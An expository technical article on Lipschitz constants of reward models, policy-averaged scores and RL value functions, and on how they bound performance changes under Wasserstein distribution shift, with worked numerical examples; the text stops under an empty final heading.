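# Lipschitz constants of reward and evaluation functions under a policy, and why they are hard to estimate

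## Lipschitz constants and the guarantee they give under distribution shift

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. It matters for evaluating AI systems because developers measure a model on a fixed set of test prompts and then release it to people who write other prompts, a change that statisticians call distribution shift. Suppose the model averages 0.9 out of 1 on the test prompts. With no assumption about the score, its average in use could be as low as 0, since a model might do well on the tested prompts and fail on all others. If the score has a small Lipschitz constant, prompts that lie close together must have similar scores, so a modest change in the prompts can move the average only modestly.

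The system under test is a policy π, a rule (usually a trained model) that assigns a probability to each response for each prompt. A reward model is a second neural network, trained on human or AI preferences, that gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Reward models are one kind of evaluation function, a term for any function that gives a numerical score to a prompt, a response, a state or a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in a longer task). To study a shift in prompts, we need a score that depends only on the prompt, so we average the reward over the policy's responses to x to get the policy-averaged score g_π(x). *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) computes its reward measure by averaging first over the responses to one prompt and then over prompts. Below, f can be any evaluation function, including g_π.

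### The steepest slope of a score

A rate of change needs a distance between inputs, and a metric supplies it. A metric assigns each pair of inputs a number d(x, x′) that is zero only when the two are identical, is the same in both directions, and never exceeds the length of a detour through a third input. For vectors the usual choice is straight-line distance; for text there are many candidates and no agreed one. The Lipschitz constant of f is the steepest slope between any two inputs:

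Lip(f) = sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / d(x, x′), over all pairs x ≠ x′.

Here sup, the supremum, is the least upper bound, so L is the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) holds for every pair. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives this definition for functions on any metric space, so the inputs need not be vectors. L can be infinite. For example, a pass/fail score on continuous inputs jumps from 0 to 1 over arbitrarily short distances, so no finite L satisfies the inequality.

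If f is differentiable and its domain is convex, the Lipschitz constant also equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in the domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Much of the work on neural networks starts from this fact. By the mean value theorem, the change in f along the straight line from x to x′ equals the slope at some point on the line times the line's length, so the ratio of the change to the distance can't exceed the largest gradient norm. Convexity ensures that the line stays inside the domain. Without it, the equality can fail. For example, suppose the inputs are numbers that lie only between 0 and 1, where the score is 1, or between 1.5 and 2.5, where the score is 0. The gradient is zero at every input, but the score drops by 1 over the distance of 0.5 between 1 and 1.5, so L = 2.

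The norm for the gradient has to match the metric on the inputs. If distance is Euclidean, the matching norm, called the dual norm, is also Euclidean. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate, the dual norm is the largest absolute partial derivative. If distance is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. The choice of metric can change the constant greatly. For example, the function that adds up the coordinates of a vector with 4,096 entries, a plausible size for a language model's internal representation, has partial derivatives that all equal 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 64 under Euclidean distance, 1 under the sum of changes and 4,096 under the largest change.

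Many networks also have kinks, points where no gradient exists. The common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged, has a kink at zero. At such points, Luo and colleagues use the largest norm in Clarke's generalised gradient, which is the set of limits of gradients at smooth points approaching the kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits.

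A global Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space, while a local constant covers a neighbourhood or some other chosen region. A local constant has to hold for fewer pairs of inputs, so it never exceeds the global one and may be much smaller. For example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is steepest at t = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so its global constant is 1/4. For t ≥ 2, the local constant is about 0.105. For a guarantee about distribution shift, the region has to contain every input that either distribution can produce, and the smallest such region gives the on-support constant. A local constant for the neighbourhood of the test prompts gives no guarantee for new prompts outside it.

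### How far the prompts have moved

The guarantee also needs a measure of the shift itself. Picture the test distribution as a heap of earth and the distribution in use as the shape into which someone must rearrange it. The Wasserstein distance, W1, is the least average distance over which the earth must travel. The formal version relies on couplings. A coupling of distributions P and Q is a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y) in which X on its own follows P and Y on its own follows Q; in effect it is a plan that matches test prompts with prompts in use. Then

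W1(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)], over all couplings of P and Q.

For vectors under Euclidean distance, *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves that some coupling attains this minimum whenever the inputs have a finite average length.

Suppose the test distribution puts 90% of its probability on the input at 1 on the number line and 10% on the input at 1.5, and the distribution in use puts 80% and 20% on them. The plan with the smallest average distance moves 10% of the probability from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the rest in place, so W1 = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If each test input is instead matched with an independent draw from the distribution in use, 18% of the probability moves from 1 to 1.5 and 8% moves back, which raises the average distance to 0.13.

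Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is 0.1 in this example. It would still be 0.1 if the two inputs were only 0.001 apart, whereas W1 would shrink to 0.0001. Slightly rewording every prompt in a test set can raise total variation to its maximum of 1 while W1 stays small, provided rewordings are close under the metric. A Lipschitz constant then converts the small W1 into a bound on how much the expected score can change.

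### The guarantee and when it is exact

Let f have Lipschitz constant L, and take any coupling (X, Y) of P and Q. Since X follows P and Y follows Q, the difference between the two average scores is the average of a difference:

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ L·E[d(X, Y)].

The inequality comes from applying the definition of L to each pair separately. It holds for every coupling, hence for the cheapest one, whose cost is W1. Exchanging P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction, and so

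|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ L·W1(P, Q).

This basic shift guarantee requires the two averages to exist and W1 to be finite, but it doesn't depend on how f was produced or what kind of network computes it. For a score between 0 and 1 with L = 2 and W1 = 0.05, the average can change by at most 0.1, so a model that averages 0.9 in testing averages at least 0.8 in use. The number-line example reaches this limit, since its score is 1 at the first input and 0 at the second, and its averages are exactly 0.9 and 0.8.

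Every pair of distributions has some function that uses up the allowance in this way. That is a consequence of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which gives W1 a second formula:

W1(P, Q) = max (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]), over all f with Lip(f) ≤ 1.

The proof in *Statistical optimal transport* starts from a general duality theorem, which replaces the search for an optimal transport plan with a search for two functions f and g. These must maximise E_P[f] + E_Q[g] subject to f(x) + g(y) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y. For a given f, the best g is the largest one the constraint permits, g(y) = inf over x of (d(x, y) − f(x)). A lower envelope of this form always has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Improving f in the same way makes it 1-Lipschitz too, and the best g for a 1-Lipschitz f is −f, which gives the formula above. Multiplying the maximising function by L gives a function for which the shift guarantee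 holds with equality. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) works in the other direction, deriving the guarantee from the duality formula by dividing an L-Lipschitz function by L to make it 1-Lipschitz.

The coupling proof shows that the bound holds with equality exactly when f(X) − f(Y) = L·d(X, Y) for almost every pair in an optimal coupling, or when the same holds with the sign reversed. The score must therefore change at its maximum rate between paired points, either always rising or always falling from P to Q. There is no particular reason to expect this of a reward model, which may be steep in some directions and flat in others. If users' prompts differ from the test prompts mostly in the flat directions, the guarantee is true but pessimistic.

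Usually f is fixed and Q is unknown, so the developer wants a guarantee for every Q within some radius ρ of the test distribution. The worst average within that radius differs from the test average by at most ρL. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) shows that a loss reaches this limit exactly if its slope, measured from some fixed point, keeps returning to L at ever greater distances. Moving a tiny amount of probability very far away can then change the average by the full ρL. A score confined to the interval from 0 to 1 cannot meet this condition, but the raw output of a reward model often has no fixed range, so it may reach the limit.

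The same inequality is also used outside language models. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) uses it to bound the loss of a controller whose deployment conditions differ from its training conditions, with a penalty proportional to the controller's Lipschitz constant. Two controllers with equal training losses can therefore have different guarantees. In language-model alignment, *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) relies on the 1-Lipschitz case to limit the effect of perturbations to its data.

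The inequality needs some care with labelled data, because the correct label also depends on the input. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) and *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) both bound the change in a loss that compares a prediction with a correct label. Both assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same under the shift, and that the loss changes slowly with the input while the label is held fixed. These conditions are not quite enough. A predictor that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the bound allows no change in the average loss, yet that loss will change if the new inputs tend to have different correct labels from the old ones. The average loss at each input must itself be Lipschitz, including the part that comes from the label's dependence on the input. The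 same is true of the policy-averaged score, because the distribution of responses depends on the prompt.

### Why an upper bound keeps the guarantee and a lower estimate loses it

Finding the exact global constant of a neural network is NP-hard, as *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) notes when discussing its own bound, so in practice developers use a substitute. One substitute is a certified upper bound, a number U that has been proved to be at least L. Since L·W1 ≤ U·W1, the inequality remains true with U in place of L, but it is weaker. Gokavarapu and colleagues state that their guarantee needs a sound bound but not a tight one. The survey by Luo and colleagues gives an example: earlier work had put the sigmoid's constant at 1, but the exact value is 1/4. Anyone who used the old figure had a valid guarantee that was four times looser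 than necessary. A bound can also be too loose to be useful. With U = 20 in the numerical example, the permitted change is 1, which is the entire range of the score.

A sampled lower estimate is the steepest slope found among the tested inputs, so it is at most L. If it is smaller than L, the real change in the average may exceed the estimate multiplied by W1. In the number-line example, every gradient sampled between 0 and 1 or between 1.5 and 2.5 is zero, however many are sampled. The estimated constant and the predicted change are therefore both 0, while the actual change is 0.1. A neural network would also assign scores to points in the gap, and its gradient would have to be at least 2 in size somewhere there, but a sample of realistic inputs contains none from the gap. Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that failing to find an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to cause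 an error, does not prove that none exists. Likewise, failing to find a steeper slope does not prove that none exists, and a Lipschitz constant must hold for all pairs of inputs.

Anjidani and colleagues predict how much a model's performance on its original data will change when a developer replaces it with a model trained on shifted data. They call the global Lipschitz constant computationally intractable and substitute a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, of the gradient norms at held-out examples. Their final bound therefore requires this quantile to be at least as large as the true constant. But they define the true constant as the supremum of those same gradient norms, so no sample quantile can exceed it. The condition holds only if the sample contains enough gradients of exactly the maximum size to fill the top percentile. A statistical guarantee covers how well the sample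 quantile approximates the population quantile, not the maximum. In their vision experiments, a simplified score built from the same ingredients ranked harmful replacements well. That may be enough for a developer deciding which updates to examine more closely, but the score does not bound the loss in performance.

Slopes measured on language models can also vary widely. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) assumes that the log-likelihood of a continuation changes at a bounded rate as the model's next-token distribution changes, with distance measured in total variation. The paper tests this by slightly perturbing the input representations of mathematics, coding and science problems, then recording the shift in the next-token distribution and the change in log-likelihood. A straight line fitted through the origin had a slope of about 0.04, while the 95th percentile of the individual ratios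 was about 1.5, nearly forty times steeper. This is decent evidence that the continuation score is usually smooth under small perturbations, but neither figure can serve as L, which must be at least as large as every ratio.

Underestimating W1, the other factor in the guarantee, also invalidates it. A developer can either fix a maximum W1 distance in advance and claim nothing beyond it, or estimate the distance from samples and add a margin for error. In high dimensions, that margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows. For inputs in a d-dimensional unit cube with d of 3 or more, *Statistical optimal transport* proves that the expected W1 distance between a distribution and a sample of n points from it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), and that no better rate holds in general. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as many samples, or about a million times as many at d = 20. The optimiser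 in *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* partly avoids the problem by keeping the candidates it scores close to its training data, but a developer who releases a model to the public cannot control the prompts in this way.

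## How the policy enters the constant

When the prompts change, the guarantee has to bound the policy-averaged score g_π, so it must use the Lipschitz constant of g_π, which can be very different from that of the reward model r. A policy that switches abruptly between responses makes g_π steep even if r barely depends on the prompt. It is also possible for g_π to stay flat where r is steep, because the policy can adapt its responses to the prompt.

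### From the reward's constants to the score's

The reward r(x, y) has two inputs and therefore two rates of change. Let L_x be the fastest rate at which the reward of a fixed response changes with the prompt, and L_y the fastest rate at which the reward changes with the response while the prompt stays fixed. L_y requires a metric on responses as well as one on prompts. The policy adds a third rate, L_π, which is the smallest number for which

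W1(π(·|x), π(·|x′)) ≤ L_π·d(x, x′), for all prompts x and x′.

Here π(·|x) is the distribution of responses to x. If the policy always gives a single response h(x) to each x, the Wasserstein distance is the distance from h(x) to h(x′), and L_π is the ordinary Lipschitz constant of h.

A change of prompt from x to x′ affects the score in two ways: the reward model scores the same responses differently, and the policy gives different responses. To separate these effects, add and subtract the average reward that the responses to x would earn at x′:

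g_π(x) − g_π(x′) = E_{y∼π(·|x)}[r(x, y) − r(x′, y)] + ( E_{y∼π(·|x)}[r(x′, y)] − E_{y∼π(·|x′)}[r(x′, y)] ).

The first term is at most L_x·d(x, x′), because every difference inside the average is. The second compares the averages of one function of y, with constant L_y, under two distributions of y. This is the shift guarantee again, applied to responses, so the term is at most L_y·W1(π(·|x), π(·|x′)), and hence at most L_y·L_π·d(x, x′). Adding the two gives

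Lip(g_π) ≤ L_x + L_y·L_π.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses the same two-term proof to bound the Lipschitz constant of a value function in a learned simulator. The formula above is the case in which future rewards have no weight. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) has a bound of the same form, L_P(1 + L_π), where a single constant L_P covers both the direct effect of the current state and its effect through the chosen action.

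The scale of the response metric doesn't affect the bound, because doubling every distance between responses halves L_y and doubles L_π, leaving their product unchanged. The bound is often loose because L_x, L_y and L_π are each a worst case. These worst cases may occur at different prompts and for different responses, but the formula combines them as if they occurred together.

### A version that needs only the reward's range

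Total variation avoids the need to choose a metric on responses. Let R be the largest difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and let L_TV be the fastest rate at which π(·|x) changes with x in total variation. Then

Lip(g_π) ≤ L_x + R·L_TV.

The proof uses a maximal coupling, which draws one response for each of the two prompts so that the responses are identical as often as possible. They differ with probability equal to the total variation distance, and when they differ, the reward changes by at most R. The resulting bound is the earlier one under a crude metric that places any two different responses at distance 1, so W1 equals total variation and L_y equals R.

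*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to a language model with an adjustable risk level, a number that sets how strongly the model should avoid rare bad outcomes. The risk level takes the place of the prompt. The paper assumes that the log-probability of every response changes at a rate of at most a constant c, and deduces that total variation changes at a rate of at most c/2. The score also includes a penalty that depends directly on the log-probabilities, which adds a separate term, the counterpart of L_x.

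Total variation can give the better bound when the reward is pass/fail. Suppose the response is a number y, the reward is 1 if y ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and the policy draws y from a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation 0.5. L_y is infinite because the reward jumps at zero, so the Wasserstein version gives no bound. But the total variation distance between the response distributions changes at a rate of at most 1/(0.5·√(2π)), or about 0.8, and R is 1. Hence g_π has a constant of at most about 0.8, and its slope reaches this bound at x = 0. The constant is finite because the policy's randomness smooths out the jump. The Wasserstein version is better if a small change of prompt makes the policy reword every response slightly, because W1 then stays small, as it does for reworded prompts.

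### How temperature changes the slope

Suppose that the prompt is a single number x and that the policy has two possible responses, such as complying with a request and refusing it. A language model computes a number called a logit for each option, divides the logits by a temperature T, and converts the results into probabilities. If the two logits differ by kx, the first response has probability σ(kx/T), where σ is the sigmoid function. Let the first response earn Δ more than the second at every prompt. Then L_x = 0, and

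g_π(x) = r₂ + Δ·σ(kx/T),

where r₂ is the reward of the second response. Since the sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, the constant of g_π is exactly Δk/(4T).

With Δ = 10 and k = 2, the constant is 5 at temperature 1 and 50 at temperature 0.1. For a shift of W1 = 0.05, the guarantee allows the average score to change by up to 0.25 at temperature 1 and up to 2.5 at temperature 0.1. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the option with the larger logit, the score jumps by 10 at x = 0, so no finite constant exists. The reward model is the same in all three cases and its scores don't depend on the prompt, so these constants can't be found by examining the reward model alone.

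A lower temperature also confines the steep part to a smaller range of prompts. The probability of the first response rises from 10% to 90% over an interval of length 2.2 at temperature 1, but over an interval of only 0.22 at temperature 0.1. Far from this interval, the policy is much flatter at temperature 0.1 than at temperature 1.

The general bound is exact here. If the two responses are a distance D apart, then L_y = Δ/D and L_π = Dk/(4T), and D cancels in the product. The log-probability bound of Liu and colleagues gives a constant twice as large. The log-probability of a very unlikely response changes at a rate close to k/T even though its probability barely changes, so their assumption holds only with c = k/T, which allows total variation to change at a rate of k/(2T), while the true maximum is k/(4T).

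Two responses are the worst case for a single choice of this kind. With any number of options and rewards that don't depend on the prompt, the slope of g_π equals 1/T times the covariance, under the policy, between an option's reward and the rate at which its logit changes with x. A covariance is at most a quarter of the product of the two ranges, so the slope is again at most Δk/(4T), where Δ is the largest difference in reward and k is the largest difference between the rates. A long response involves a separate choice for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the choice of an early token whose logits are nearly tied can change the rest of the response and its reward.

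### Slopes that cancel in the average

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one. If the prompt changes from "17 + 5" to "17 + 6", the reward for the response "22" falls from 1 to 0, so the reward is steep in the prompt. It is also steep in the response, since only one number is right for each prompt. Yet a policy that answers both prompts correctly scores 1 on both. In the decomposition above, the first term is +1, because the old response is wrong for the new prompt, and the second is −1, because the policy replaces it with the correct response. The bound adds the absolute values of the two terms, so it allows a change of 2, although the actual change is 0.

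The same cancellation happens outside arithmetic. A good reward model should penalise a response meant for a different prompt, and a good policy should change its responses when the prompt changes. The better the reward model and policy are at this, the more the two effects cancel and the more L_x + L_y·L_π overstates the slope of g_π.

Slopes can also cancel when the policy doesn't depend on the prompt. Suppose it gives two responses with equal probability, and one's reward rises with x at rate s while the other's falls at the same rate. Then L_π = 0 and g_π is flat, but the bound is still s. If the probabilities are 75% and 25%, the slope of g_π is s/2. Bounding g_π directly would avoid this looseness, but g_π is an average over every response the policy might give, and no single network computes it. Anyone working from the networks therefore has to bound r and π separately.

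The average reward can stay flat while the rewards of the worst responses change. Liu and colleagues measure the worst responses with conditional value-at-risk, the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses. They prove that this measure differs between two reward distributions by at most W1/α, which raises the bound on the constant to (L_x + L_y·L_π)/α. For the worst 5% of responses, the bound is twenty times larger. The constant itself may increase less. In the two-response example at temperature 1, the steepest slope rises from 5 to 19, while the bound is 100. Still, a developer can't use the average score's constant for the worst responses.

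### A shift in prompts and a shift in the policy

Users who write new kinds of prompts change the prompt distribution from P to Q while the policy stays fixed. The guarantee for this case follows directly from the bound on Lip(g_π):

|E_P[g_π] − E_Q[g_π]| ≤ (L_x + L_y·L_π)·W1(P, Q).

*The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) applies the underlying inequality to the value function of a learned model of an environment.

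A developer who retrains the model, or only lowers its temperature, changes the policy from π to π′ while the prompts may stay the same. At any one prompt the reward is then a function of the response alone, so the change in its average is at most L_y times the distance between the two response distributions. Averaging over prompts gives

|E_P[g_π] − E_P[g_π′]| ≤ L_y·E_{x∼P}[W1(π(·|x), π′(·|x))].

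Neither L_x nor L_π appears, because the prompts stay the same. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* proves the step for a single state, using actions instead of responses. The formula covers one response per prompt. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) proves that, for tasks with many steps, no such bound on the average distance between policies holds in general, even when the policies and the environment are Lipschitz.

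There is a total variation version here too, with R in place of L_y. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) uses one to compare a model's average loss on the responses it generates with its average loss on the stored responses in a preference dataset. The prompts are the same in both, so this is a policy shift, even though no model has been retrained. Razeghi shows that the total variation distance between the joint distributions of prompts and responses equals the average of the distances at each prompt. The paper bounds the difference in loss by 2·L_max·TV for a loss between 0 and L_max, but L_max·TV is enough. The factor of 2 is necessary only if the loss can range from −L_max to L_max. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.3, the averages differ by at most 0.3, while the paper's bound gives 0.6.

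If both the prompts and the policy change, the two bounds add:

|E_P[g_π] − E_Q[g_π′]| ≤ Lip(g_π)·W1(P, Q) + L_y·E_{x∼Q}[W1(π(·|x), π′(·|x))].

This version changes the prompts first, so it compares the policies on the new prompts, which the developer may not have. Changing the policy first lets the developer compare the policies on the test prompts, but the formula then requires the new policy's constant.

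The temperature example shows how differently a prompt shift and a policy shift can affect the score. With r₂ = 0 and every test prompt at x = 0.5, the average score at temperature 1 is 7.31. Moving the prompts to 0.4 lowers it to 6.90, a change of 0.41, which is within the bound of 0.5. Keeping the prompts at 0.5 and lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the score to almost 10, a change of 2.69, which is exactly the policy-shift bound. Under this colder policy, moving the prompts from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the score by only 0.003, but the bound is 5, because the constant of 50 comes from prompts near x = 0 that neither distribution contains.

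A developer can measure the effect of a policy shift before release, without a Lipschitz constant, by running the new policy on the test prompts and scoring its responses. For this shift, the bound is useful mainly when scoring is expensive, for instance when people have to do it. A developer can't measure the effect of a prompt shift this way before release, because users have not yet written the new prompts.

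Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, draw the same distinction for a different quantity, the reward model's average error. A reward model learns from responses that earlier policies gave, but as training changes the policy, it has to score different kinds of responses. They bound its average error by its root-mean-square error on the training data times an amplification factor. That factor is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor, both computed from ratios of new to old probabilities. Suppose users send only half of the prompts in the training data, each twice as often as before. The prompt factor is then about 1.41. Suppose also that each prompt has two possible responses, and that the new policy gives one of them with probability 0.9, while the old policy gave it with probability 0.1. The policy factor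 is then about 2.85. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the average error is at most about 0.4. The method needs no metric, but the factor is infinite if a new prompt or response had zero probability in the training data. A Lipschitz bound can still cover such an input if it is close to inputs in the training data.

### The on-support constant

The last step of the temperature example suggests that we can improve the constant by leaving out the steep slopes at prompts that never occur. Let S be the set of prompts that P or Q can produce (the union of their supports). Let L_S, the on-support constant of a score f, be the steepest slope of f between any two prompts in S.

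McShane's extension theorem shows that L_S is enough for the guarantee. According to the theorem, which Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions*, use to certify systems from limited data, a real-valued Lipschitz function on any subset of a metric space extends to the whole space without an increase in its constant. One extension is

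F(x) = inf over s in S of (f(s) + L_S·d(x, s)).

At a prompt in S, choosing s = x gives f(x), and no other s gives less, because f changes at a rate of at most L_S within S. So F equals f on S. Moving x by some distance changes every expression inside the infimum by at most L_S times that distance, so F has constant L_S everywhere. Now apply the shift guarantee to F. Since P and Q produce only prompts in S, F and f have the same averages under both distributions, and therefore

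|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ L_S·W1(P, Q).

The slopes of f outside S have no effect, however steep they are. The coupling proof gives the same result, because both members of every pair it compares lie in S.

In the temperature example, suppose that no prompt lies within 0.5 of the switching point x = 0. The steepest remaining slope is then between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. At temperature 1, the constant falls only from 5 to 4.6. At temperature 0.1, it falls from 50 to 10. Under greedy decoding, it falls from infinity to 10, so a shift of W1 = 0.05 can change the average score by at most 0.5. This is because probability has to move a distance of at least 1 to cross the gap, so at most 5% of it can cross, and each crossing changes the score by 10.

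As in the earlier number-line example, we cannot find this constant from the gradients at the prompts in S, because they are all zero under greedy decoding. *Global Lipschitz extension preserving local constants* (2020) gives a similar example, with a constant of 1.

The extension also allows for a few prompts outside S. Suppose that the score has range R, that P produces only prompts in S, and that Q produces prompts outside S with probability at most ε. Clip F to the range of the score, which doesn't increase its constant. F and f then differ by at most R, and only on the prompts outside S, so

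|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ L_S·W1(P, Q) + R·ε.

If 1% of users' prompts fall in the excluded interval of the greedy example, the permitted change rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

S depends on Q, the distribution of prompts in use, which the developer doesn't know before release. Without the allowance for ε, a prompt that one user in a million writes counts as much as the most common one. Under greedy decoding, two such prompts, at −0.05 and 0.05, raise L_S from 10 to 100. With the allowance, the developer needs a limit on ε, which is a claim about future users. Sullivan and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for a system with a known Lipschitz constant, a few measured outputs and an unknown distribution of inputs. The constant restricts which inputs can cause a failure but not how often they occur, so in general the best available bound on the probability of failure is 1.

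Retraining can also change L_S while the prompts and the reward model stay the same. If new training moves the switching point from 0 to 0.7, into a region where users do write prompts, the constant returns to 50 at temperature 0.1 and becomes infinite under greedy decoding. The old value therefore can't be used for the new policy. Training that maximises the reward moves the policy towards whatever responses the reward model scores highly.

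Restricting L_x and L_y to the responses that the policy can give excludes no responses if the language model samples from its full distribution, because every sequence of tokens then has some positive probability. Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens produce a smaller set, but that set differs from prompt to prompt and changes whenever the developer retrains the model.

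## Value functions in multi-step tasks

The bound L_x + L_y·L_π covers one response to one prompt. An agent that fixes a bug or steers a robot takes many actions, and each action affects the state in which it takes the next one. If two runs start in slightly different states, the policy takes slightly different actions. The next states then differ because both the starting states and the actions did, and the policy reacts to this larger difference. The total reward adds up the effects over all steps, so it can be much steeper than the reward for any single step.

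### A recursion for the constant

In reinforcement learning, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and p(·|s, a) is the distribution of the next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total that the policy collects from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and the policy chooses all later ones. The Bellman equation connects the two:

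Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E_{s′∼p(·|s,a)}[V(s′)], where V(s) = E_{a∼π(·|s)}[Q(s, a)].

*On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making* (Rachelson and Lagoudakis, 2010) uses this equation to bound L_Q, the Lipschitz constant of Q. It defines the distance between two state-action pairs as the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions. Under this metric, L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and L_p is the most the next-state distribution can move, in W1, per unit of distance between pairs. L_π is defined as before, with states in place of prompts.

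If the task lasts one step, Q is just the reward, with constant L_1 = L_r. Now suppose that Q has constant L_n when n steps remain, and compare two states a distance δ apart. The policy's action distributions differ by at most L_π·δ, so the state-action pairs differ by at most (1 + L_π)δ, and V changes by at most L_n(1 + L_π)δ. One step earlier, a change of δ in the state-action pair moves the next-state distribution by at most L_p·δ. By the shift guarantee, the average of V over next states then changes by at most L_p(1 + L_π)L_n·δ. Adding the change in the immediate reward gives a constant for n + 1 steps:

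L_{n+1} = L_r + γL_p(1 + L_π)·L_n.

Let c = γL_p(1 + L_π), the factor by which a difference can grow in one step after discounting. Then L_n = L_r(1 + c + … + c^(n−1)). If c < 1, this sum converges as the number of steps increases, and

L_Q ≤ L_r / (1 − γL_p(1 + L_π)).

If c ≥ 1, the sum is finite for any fixed number of steps but has no limit.

Dann and colleagues give a version for V with separate constants for changes in the state and in the action, marked by superscripts:

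Lip(V) ≤ (L_r^s + L_π·L_r^a) / (1 − γ(L_p^s + L_π·L_p^a)), if γ(L_p^s + L_π·L_p^a) < 1.

The separation helps when the next state depends less on the action than on the current state. Suppose γ = 0.99, L_π = 1, and the next state changes at rate 0.9 with the current state but only 0.1 with the action. The separated growth factor is 0.99 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.99, so the bound is finite. The earlier formula uses L_p = 0.9 for both, so its factor is 1.78 and it gives no bound.

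Neither version allows for actions that correct a deviation. Suppose the next state is 1.2s + a and the policy plays a = −0.7s. Each step then halves the state, but the separated formula adds 1.2 and 0.7 and again gives no bound at γ = 0.99. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) applies the recursion to the combined effect of policy and environment, whose constant here is 0.5. If the reward equals the state, the bound is 1/(1 − 0.495), or about 2. As with g_π, this approach requires bounding the combined system directly.

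The bound for an optimal policy does not contain L_π. Gelada and colleagues and *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) both obtain L_r/(1 − γL_p), with constants that need to cover only changes of state under a fixed action. L_π drops out because the optimal value is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions, and the maximum of several functions with constant L also has constant L. An optimal policy may switch actions abruptly, but unlike the greedy policy in the temperature example, it does so only where the two actions are equally good. If a policy falls short of the optimum by at most ε in every state, its value differs between two states by at most the optimal constant times the distance between them, plus ε. This applies only to the reward for which the policy is nearly optimal. If a developer scores the same policy with a different evaluation function,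 the score can jump where the policy switches actions.

Once V and Q have finite Lipschitz constants, the earlier guarantees apply to them. A shift in the starting states changes the expected total reward by at most Lip(V)·W1. Maran, Metelli and Restelli bound the loss from a change of policy in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*. Their bound is L_Q/(1 − γ) times the W1 distance between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the states the old policy visits. L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of the new policy's Q.

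The environment may also change, for instance when a developer tests an agent in a simulator and then releases it. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) assume that each simulated transition is within W1 distance Δ of the real one. After n steps under the same actions, the state distributions are at most Δ(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)) apart, where K is the smaller of the two environments' transition constants. With Δ = 0.01 and K = 1.15, this bound grows from 0.01 after one step to 1.02 after 20. They prove the bound is tight for deterministic linear transitions.

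### An example where the constant is exact, then infinite

Maran and colleagues test the bound on a task with only one action, so L_π = 0. The state is a number between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies it by L_p = 1.15 and clips the result to that range. The reward equals the state, so L_r = 1. With γ = 0.75, the growth factor is 0.8625 and the bound is 1/(1 − 0.8625), or about 7.27. The slope of V at s = 0 is the sum of the powers of 0.8625, which equals the bound. So no formula that uses only these constants can give a smaller bound.

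With γ = 0.9, the growth factor is 1.035 and the slope at 0 is infinite. V(0) is 0 and V(0.01) is about 0.91, so the average slope between them is 91. It rises to 344 between 0 and 0.0001, and to 1,128 between 0 and 0.000001. Yet the reward, the transitions and the policy are all Lipschitz, and nothing in the task is random. Gelada and colleagues point out that their condition on the transitions becomes unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time. A finite constant then exists, but it can still be large. If this task stops after 100 steps, the constant is 863.

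A similar task shows that the difference in return between two policies cannot, in general, be bounded by a constant times the distance between them. The agent starts at 0, the next state is 1.15(s + a) capped at 1, and the reward is −s. A policy that always plays 0 stays at 0 and has a return of 0. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is −2.7 for a policy that always plays 0.01 and −0.14 for one that always plays 0.0001. The difference in return per unit of distance from the first policy therefore rises from about 270 to about 1,430, and it keeps rising as the action shrinks.

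### How often the condition holds

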